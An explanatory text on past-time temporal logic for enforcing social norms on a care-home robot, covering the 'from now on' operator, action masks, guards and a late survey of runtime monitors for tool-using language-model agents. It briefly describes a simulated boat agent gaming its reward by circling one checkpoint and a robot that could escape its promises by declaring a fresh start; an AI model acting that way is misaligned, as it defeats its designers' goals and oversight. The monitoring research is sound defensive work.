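Adding an event to the left-hand side of `since` ends only one condition, but the designer may want to end all of them when the robot moves to a new household. Laroussinie and colleagues study an operator that can do this, `N`, which they read as "from now on". `N p` is true at a step exactly when `p` would be true if the trace began at that step.

Their example extends the alarm rule `G (alarm → O problem)`, which allows an alarm only if there has been a problem. The alarm now has a reset button, and the rule should start afresh after each reset. A first attempt is

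`G (reset → G (alarm → O problem))`

Consider a problem at step 0, a reset at step 1 and an alarm at step 2. The formula is true, because `O` reaches back past the reset to the old problem. With `N` it becomes

`G (reset → N G (alarm → O problem))`

Now the trace inside `N` begins at step 1 and contains no problem, so the alarm at step 2 is a violation. The reset step remains part of the trace, so a problem at that step would still justify the alarm.

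Let `fresh` be true when the robot and a resident make a fresh start. Copying the pattern gives `G (fresh → N G (ask → ¬Y O refuse))`, which fails at the second fresh start. The part after the first `N` stays in force forever, so a refusal between the two fresh starts still forbids questions after the second. The alarm rule works across resets because it *requires* an earlier problem, and a problem since the latest reset is also a problem since every earlier one. The refusal norm instead *forbids* questions after an earlier refusal, so each older starting point makes it stricter.

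Each version of the norm therefore has to end when the next one begins. With `start` for `¬Y true`, as before, this formula works:

`G ((start ∨ fresh) → N ((ask → ¬Y O refuse) W (fresh ∧ ¬start)))`

Inside `N`, `start` is true at the fresh start itself, so `fresh ∧ ¬start` identifies the next fresh start. To monitor the norm, the robot resets its stored values just before it reads a row that contains `fresh`.

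For this norm alone, the since operator (`S`) is enough. `G (ask → (fresh ∨ ¬Y (¬fresh S refuse)))` gives the same verdicts as the version with `N` and is shorter. `N` becomes useful when many norms must reset together, because the designer can put them all inside a single `N` instead of adding `fresh` to every past condition. But `N` discards all earlier history, with the same effects as the reset in the table above. If the robot could declare a fresh start by itself, it could escape all its promises. It would also forget that the resident's daughter, who has moved with her to the new home, refused to be photographed. A change of household calls for `N` only if none of the old conditions should survive, and `S` is better for dropping them one at a time.

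`N` doesn't delete any data. A formula outside it, such as the `O refuse` in the night nurse's report, still covers the whole day.

The `N` operator also explains why translations between past and future formulas are restricted. Two formulas that agree at step 0 may differ later, but with `N` in front of each they agree at every step, because `N` treats the current step as step 0. For instance, `N (¬reopen S refuse)` is equivalent to `refuse` at every step.

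### The price of N

The added computational complexity of `N` arises when a designer analyses norms before the robot runs. The designer may test satisfiability by checking whether any trace satisfies a formula. If none does, the norms contradict each other. Model checking determines whether every possible run of a model of the robot satisfies the formula. Sistla and Clarke showed in the 1980s that both problems are PSPACE-complete with ordinary past and future operators, and Laroussinie and colleagues proved that they become EXPSPACE-complete when `N` is added.

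PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with input size, for example with its square. EXPSPACE allows exponential growth. For an input of size 50, the square is 2,500, while 2⁵⁰ is more than a quadrillion. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

The complexity increases because `N` may occur under `G`, and then every step can be a new beginning. At each step, the automaton that Laroussinie and colleagues construct continues one branch with the old history and starts an extra one with an empty history. A single `N` under a single `G`, which is the form of the fresh-start norm, is enough to cause the higher complexity.

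These are worst-case results in the length of the formula. For a fixed formula, model checking has the same complexity in the size of the robot's model as for future-only formulas. Checking a single path is also much easier than checking all possible runs. Laroussinie and colleagues give an algorithm for it whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the path and the square of the formula's length. A care home can therefore easily check the log to see whether its robot respected last month's fresh start, even if proving in advance that the robot always will is infeasible.

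## From remembered facts to permitted actions

A stored refusal makes no difference until something connects it with the robot's choice of what to do next. An action mask makes this connection by giving each action a condition and offering the robot only the actions whose condition is true. At the AAAI conference in 2024, Varricchione and colleagues presented masks in which every condition is a pure-past formula. Part of a mask for the care-home robot could look like this:

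| Action | Offered when this is true |
|---|---|
| propose a walk | `¬(¬reopen S refuse)` |
| take the resident's arm | `¬withdraw S consent` |
| move a draughts piece | `¬(¬person_turn S robot_turn)` |
| wait | `true` |

The conditions on walks, touch and draughts come from earlier norms, with the `Y` removed. The refusal norm needs `Y` because it applies at the step of the question and has to refer to the step before. A mask uses the history up to the moment of choice, before the question has been added as a row, so it doesn't need `Y`. On the eight-step trace, the refusal at step 2 removes the walk from the robot's options for steps 3 and 4, and the reopening at step 4 restores it for step 5, as the norm requires.

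A mask can enforce only part of the consent norm. The norm requires `¬withdraw` to hold at the step of the touch itself, but the robot chooses its action before that step, so the mask cannot check whether the person withdraws consent during it. Shorter steps leave less time unchecked, but the robot still needs a way to stop a movement it has started.

### One drink and one snack per guest

Varricchione and colleagues tested their masks on a simulated robot that serves coke, beer, biscuits and chips to four guests on a 5×5 grid. The robot learns by trial and error and earns a reward for each completed delivery. It can't tell children from adults and doesn't remember whom it has served, so without further guidance it would learn to bring anything to anyone by the shortest route. The mask restricts only one action, `serve`. In the notation used here, its condition is that for some guest `g`:

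```
at_g ∧ ( (holding_food ∧ ¬O served_food_g)
       ∨ (holding_drink ∧ ¬O served_drink_g
            ∧ (¬minor_g ∨ ¬holding_alcohol)) )
```

Read aloud, this means: "The robot is next to a guest. Either it is holding food and has never served this guest food, or it is holding a drink, has never served this guest a drink, and the guest is an adult or the drink is alcohol-free." (Strictly, `at_g` means that the robot is in the guest's cell of the grid.) Some cases:

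| Guest | Already served | Robot is holding | `serve` offered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | nothing | beer | yes |
| adult | beer | coke | no |
| adult | beer | chips | yes |
| child | nothing | beer | no |
| child | biscuits | coke | yes |

The `O` matters only if `served_drink_g` is an event, true only at the step when the robot hands over the drink. Varricchione and colleagues describe it as true if the guest has been served a drink previously. If another program already maintains that fact, `served_drink_g` is a flag and the `O` adds nothing.

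With four guests and two kinds of item, the mask has to store eight bits. The learner needs them too, because standing beside a guest while holding a coke is useful only if the guest hasn't had a drink. Varricchione and colleagues therefore add the mask's stored values to the learner's description of its situation. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can then find the best behaviour the mask allows. The eight bits add only eight features to the description, but they can multiply the number of situations by up to 256.

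The comparison agent used a restraining bolt, in which an outside authority steers a learner with extra rewards. Each agent had 10 runs of 4,000 iterations, with at most 1,000 steps per iteration. The restraining-bolt agent broke the rules a median of 164.5 times. This is probably a count per run, which would mean about one violation every 24 iterations. The masked agent can't break the rules, because `serve` is missing from its options whenever serving would be a violation. It also earned higher rewards and learned to complete all four serving tasks sooner. Varricchione and colleagues think this is because it had fewer actions to choose from.

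Some of the 164.5 violations probably came from random exploration. Both agents had an exploration rate of 0.2, which normally means that one action in five is random, and only the agent without a mask could commit a violation by randomly choosing `serve`. The figure therefore doesn't show how often an agent steered by rewards would commit violations after training. But violations during training also matter, because a robot learning in a real care home would be experimenting on the residents.

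Another experiment used the *since* operator, `S`. A boat had to sail clockwise round a track with four checkpoints, earning points each time it reached one from the right direction. Without a mask, the boat learned to collect points by going back and forth over a single checkpoint and made no progress round the track. The mask allows each movement only if the latest checkpoint was a suitable one. For example, the boat can move west only if its latest checkpoint was south or east, which is written `¬(north ∨ west) S (south ∨ east)`. With conditions like this, the boat learned to complete its laps.

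### What a mask takes for granted

The guarantee holds only if the names in the trace are correct. If the robot mistakes a fourteen-year-old for an adult, `minor_g` is false and the mask lets it serve her a beer. The simulation supplied every name correctly, so the experiment did not test this kind of error. The mask can use different information from the learner, so a care home could connect the mask to a reliable system for recognising residents while the learner works only with positions and objects.

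Varricchione and colleagues also assume that every possible history leaves at least one action available. This is easy to ensure in the party example, because the mask never restricts movement. In the boat example, if all four movements have conditions like the one for west, none of those conditions is true until the boat has passed a checkpoint, so the boat has to start on one.

An older technique called a shield derives the permitted actions automatically. The designer uses future operators to write a norm about the whole run and supplies a simplified model of the environment. A program then treats the robot and its surroundings as opponents in a game and works out which actions keep the robot safe whatever its surroundings do. This takes time doubly exponential in the length of the norm. A mask needs neither that computation nor a model, but the designer has to write the condition for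 each action by hand. Varricchione and colleagues prove that masks can restrict actions in every way that shields can, provided they have the same information.

*Pure Past Action Masking for Safe Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from Utrecht University, extends masks to several agents. It first builds a central mask for their joint actions, then splits it into individual masks that work without communication. The individual masks can be stricter than the central one. If two robots each reach the same guest with a drink, the central mask only has to stop them from both serving at the same step. Without communication, the individual masks have to hold one robot back even if the other is about to turn away.

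### Why a mask suits refusals better than promises

A robot complies with a refusal norm if the mask removes the forbidden action from its options. But a promise requires an action, and a mask can't make the robot take it. The mask can allow `fetch_water` at every step while the robot picks something else every time. If the promise has no deadline, no finite history breaks it, so there is never a violation for the mask to prevent.

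With a deadline, the designer can remove the alternatives when time runs short. Suppose the robot promises water within ten minutes and the trip takes three. Once the promise has been open for seven minutes, the robot should have no option except fetching the water, so every other brief action gets the condition

`¬(¬(kept ∨ released) S[7,∞) promised)`

Longer actions need an earlier limit. A five-minute game of draughts has to begin before the promise is two minutes old, so its condition uses 2 instead of 7. The designer needs to know how long each action takes. If someone has locked the kitchen, the robot can do nothing after seven minutes. If the resident falls, the mask stops the robot from calling a nurse unless the designer has exempted that action.

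van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, prove that an agent can always comply with norms that only forbid actions, however many apply at once. Their agent has a `wait` action that no such norm rules out. Norms that require actions come with no such guarantee, because two of them may require different actions at the same step, or one may require something impossible.

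The proof depends on the norms being about actions, but some norms are about states. For example, if the resident asks to be alone, the norm forbids being in her room, so a robot that waits there violates it.

If none of the actions the agent would choose by itself complies with the norms, the method, unlike a mask, also lets it take any other possible action that does. For example, a robot that was about to start a chat would fetch the water instead if a norm required it to do so at that step.

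### Past conditions and future duties

Another approach is to make the robot's program out of rules that lead from the past to the future. Gabbay (1989), in *The Declarative Past and Imperative Future*, introduced this idea, and it became the basis of a programming language called MetateM. Fisher (1996), in *An introduction to executable temporal logics*, explains how it works. Each rule has a condition on the past on its left and a constraint on the future on its right. Running the program means building a trace step by step that makes all the rules true. Both kinds of norm fit this form:

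`(¬reopen S refuse) → X ¬ask`

`promised → F kept`

At each step, MetateM finds the rules whose conditions are true and must satisfy their right-hand sides. The refusal rule leaves it no choice, but the promise rule gives it two options, because `F kept` is equivalent to `kept ∨ X F kept`. The program can either keep the promise now or carry the duty over to the next step. MetateM satisfies as many of these duties as it can at each step, and when two conflict, it starts with the older one.

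This strategy is what gets the water delivered, because the rule by itself would let the program postpone the duty forever.

Releases are harder to handle. If the rule is `promised → F (kept ∨ released)`, the program might try to satisfy it by making `released` true, although only the resident can do that. The designer can let a past formula carry the duty instead:

`(¬(kept ∨ released) S promised) → X fetch`

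Here `fetch` means that the robot is working on the errand. Until the resident releases the robot, it has to work on the errand at every step, so it can't finish tidying the table first.

According to Fisher, when the rules contradict each other at some step, MetateM goes back to an earlier choice, undoes everything after it and tries another option. Backtracking works while a program is still deciding what to do, but a robot that has already told two people "yes" can't undo either answer.

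### Guards and lookahead

To avoid contradictions of this kind, the robot must consider where its next action could lead. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, study how far ahead it has to look. They define a guard as a function that maps each history to the set of next states it allows. Unlike a mask, a guard can also use a model of everything that could happen later. It should prevent every violation, allow every run that complies, and always leave the system an allowed next state. A guard enforces a norm perfectly if it allows exactly the runs that comply.

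No guard can perfectly enforce a promise without a deadline. If the robot can either chat or deliver the water at each step, a perfect guard has to let it chat at step 1, because it could still deliver at step 2. The same argument applies at every later step, so the guard allows the robot to chat forever. A guard can ensure that the water arrives only by requiring delivery by a particular step. This adds a deadline that nobody agreed on and blocks runs in which the robot would have delivered later.

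Safety norms are easier to enforce, and Alechina and colleagues prove that a guard can enforce them perfectly if it looks far enough ahead. Their example has six states and a single choice, at the start. One path leads through two harmless states into a state that violates the norm, where the system then stays. The other path never violates the norm. In the care home, the equivalent choice might be between accompanying Ben round the garden, which makes the robot miss a deadline, and going straight to the kitchen.

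- If the guard looks three steps ahead, it detects the violation at the end of the garden path and allows only the kitchen.
- If it looks two steps ahead, it allows the robot to set out for the garden. One step later the violation comes within range, and the guard has no next state left to allow.

The second case is a dead end, where the robot hasn't violated a norm yet but every continuation will. In some models, the guard has to look as far ahead as the longest path that doesn't repeat a state, because the violation may come only at the end of that path. For a norm that some condition must always hold, the guard never needs to look further ahead than the number of states. By then any path has repeated a state, and if there was no violation on the way, the system can follow that loop forever without violating the norm.

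Looking so far ahead at every step would be slow, but for many safety norms a program can compute the states to avoid in advance. It starts with the states that violate the norm, adds every state whose successors are all in the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The guard then needs to look only one step ahead to avoid entering the set. Computing the set takes time at most proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. For norms about the past, each state also has to include the monitor's stored bits and the time left until each deadline, which can make the model very large.

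One step of lookahead is also enough if the system can always stay where it is without violating the norm. This is why prohibitions on actions are much easier to enforce than deadlines. A robot can avoid asking a question by standing still, but it can miss a deadline that way.

A designer who writes a mask has to do this kind of calculation by hand. Varricchione and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run empty. Whenever the controller opens or closes the valve, the valve has to keep that setting for at least three seconds. They allow it to open the valve under the condition

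`level ≤ 93 ∧ (close → (Y close ∧ Y Y close))`

The 93-litre limit replaces lookahead. The open valve lets in at most 2 litres a second, so a tank that starts with no more than 93 litres holds no more than 99 after three seconds. Similarly, the controller may close the valve only if the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 1 litre can flow out each second.

These two conditions leave the mask incomplete. One second after the valve opens at 93 litres, the tank might hold 95. The controller may not choose "open", because the level is above 93, and it may not choose "close", because the valve has been open for only a second. It needs a third action, leaving the valve alone. That action needs its own condition, or the tank could overflow while the controller does nothing.

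### Two promises the robot can't both keep

Suppose the robot can carry only one thing at a time, and fetching anything from the kitchen takes three steps. At step 0 it promises Anna water by step 5. At step 1 Ben asks for tea by step 6, and the robot agrees. That conversation takes all of step 1, so the robot can't start either errand until step 2.

If it serves Anna first, she has her water at step 4, but Ben gets his tea at step 7, one step late. If it serves Ben first, Anna has to wait until step 7, which is two steps late. At least one promise will be broken by step 6, so the mistake was to agree at step 1. Whether a guard prevents it depends on the lookahead:

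| Lookahead | May the robot promise the tea at step 1? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | no | the robot keeps its promise to Anna |
| 5 steps | yes | the guard allows nothing after step 1 |
| 2 steps | yes | if the robot serves Anna first, the guard allows nothing after step 4 |
| none | yes | if the robot serves Anna first, it breaks its promise to Ben at step 6 |

Even a six-step lookahead isn't enough if the model includes Ben releasing the robot from its promise. The guard allows a step if *some* continuation complies, and in one continuation Ben says he doesn't want tea after all. The guard would therefore let the robot promise anything to anyone. The designer has to leave releases out of the lookahead or use a method such as a shield, which requires the robot to be able to comply whatever other people do.

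A mask can prevent the mistake without lookahead by controlling when the robot may make a promise, though it can't make the robot fetch the tea. The condition `¬(¬(kept ∨ released) S promised)` allows `promise` only while no other promise is open. This also blocks promises the robot could have kept, such as tea for Ben at step 7 or tomorrow morning.

If the robot has already made both promises, no mask or guard can keep it from breaking at least one. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe a robot in a care facility that must leave the room immediately when a patient's family arrives, and must hold a device immediately when the physician asks. When both happen at once, the robot could stop. It would then comply in a weak sense, because it never takes a forbidden step. But the family and the physician would both say it had broken their norm, so van Riemsdijk and colleagues define a stronger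 kind of compliance in which stopping counts as a violation.

MetateM's rule of taking the oldest duty first would have the robot serve Anna. Penalties like those described earlier would do the same if both promises counted equally and the penalty grew with the delay. Neither method has the robot tell Ben at step 2 that his tea will be late. A designer should add a rule for this, because Ben could then release the robot from its promise or ask someone else.

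### History rules for language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026, several projects began enforcing rules about past events on agents driven by language models. These agents act through tool calls, which are requests to run a program, such as sending an email or changing a booking. Each call is a separate event that a program can record and block, so traces are much easier to get from these agents than from robots.

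*LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a system that checks each call before it takes effect. It compares the call with trusted evidence, a snapshot of the current data and a journal of earlier events. Its rules use three past operators, ONCE, SINCE and PREVIOUS. ONCE and SINCE correspond to `O` and `S`, but PREVIOUS refers to the preceding *relevant* event, whereas `Y` refers to the preceding step, whatever happened then. In the care home, a norm that used PREVIOUS to refer to the last answer would still pick out a refusal if a television switched on between the refusal and a question.

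When LEANGUARD blocks a call, it returns the rules that failed and a hint. An action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A mask suits a robot with a short list of actions, but an email can be worded in too many ways to list, so checking the finished call is more practical. The rules run as compiled code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The paper proves that the evaluator returns "true" for exactly the histories that satisfy the formula. The proof represents the trace from the newest event to the oldest, which makes it possible to use an existing Lean library for temporal logic.

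*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system whose rules can refer to the results of earlier tool calls but not to the result of the current one, so a call that complied when the agent made it still complies after its result enters the trace. The consent norm does not guarantee this because it includes the condition `¬withdraw`.

The survey *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, a system that treats a conversation as a trace. TemporalGuard converts each message into true-or-false propositions, then checks them against safety rules written with past-time operators. *SoK* notes that these rules can't limit a rate, such as the proportion of false alarms over a moving period, because the logic has no arithmetic.

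It is harder to say how well such rules work in practice. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies MonPoly, the monitor for first-order past formulas, to recorded behaviour from two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. According to the study, most existing defences check each call or prompt by itself. The study also examines whether the benchmarks record enough history to test anything more, and finds that enforcing rules about the past requires better records, including reliable information about where data came from. A robot's designer faces the same problem, because a log that omits who refused what can't be used to check whether the refusal norm worked.

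### Tests on robots

Research on robots has focused more on tasks than on social norms. In *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents to complete sequences of tasks within time limits. They translate each formula into an automaton with clocks and reward the agent for satisfying the formula. They run all three tests in simulation, two on grids, one of which is only partly observable, and one in an office with a service robot. The method relies on rewards, so it doesn't remove forbidden actions in advance as a mask does.

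*Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a Brown University dissertation (Quartey, 2026), uses language models to turn spoken or written instructions into explicit task constraints that a person can inspect before the robot plans its movements. It also develops skills that predict their own effects in symbolic form, such as whether the robot is holding an object. A robot that makes promises needs something similar, because `kept` should become true when the resident has her water, not merely when the robot finishes moving its arm. However, the dissertation's constraints concern tasks, and it doesn't address promises or refusals.

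None of this work tests past-time social norms on a physical robot with human participants. Such a trial may exist elsewhere, but the evidence here consists of proofs, simulations and recorded tool calls. A trial would have to test what the drinks experiment assumed, such as that the robot recognises a guest it has already served. It could also show how people react to a robot that follows its mask. For example, a resident who refused a walk earlier, and would now enjoy one but hasn't mentioned it since, may think the robot is indifferent when it doesn't offer again.
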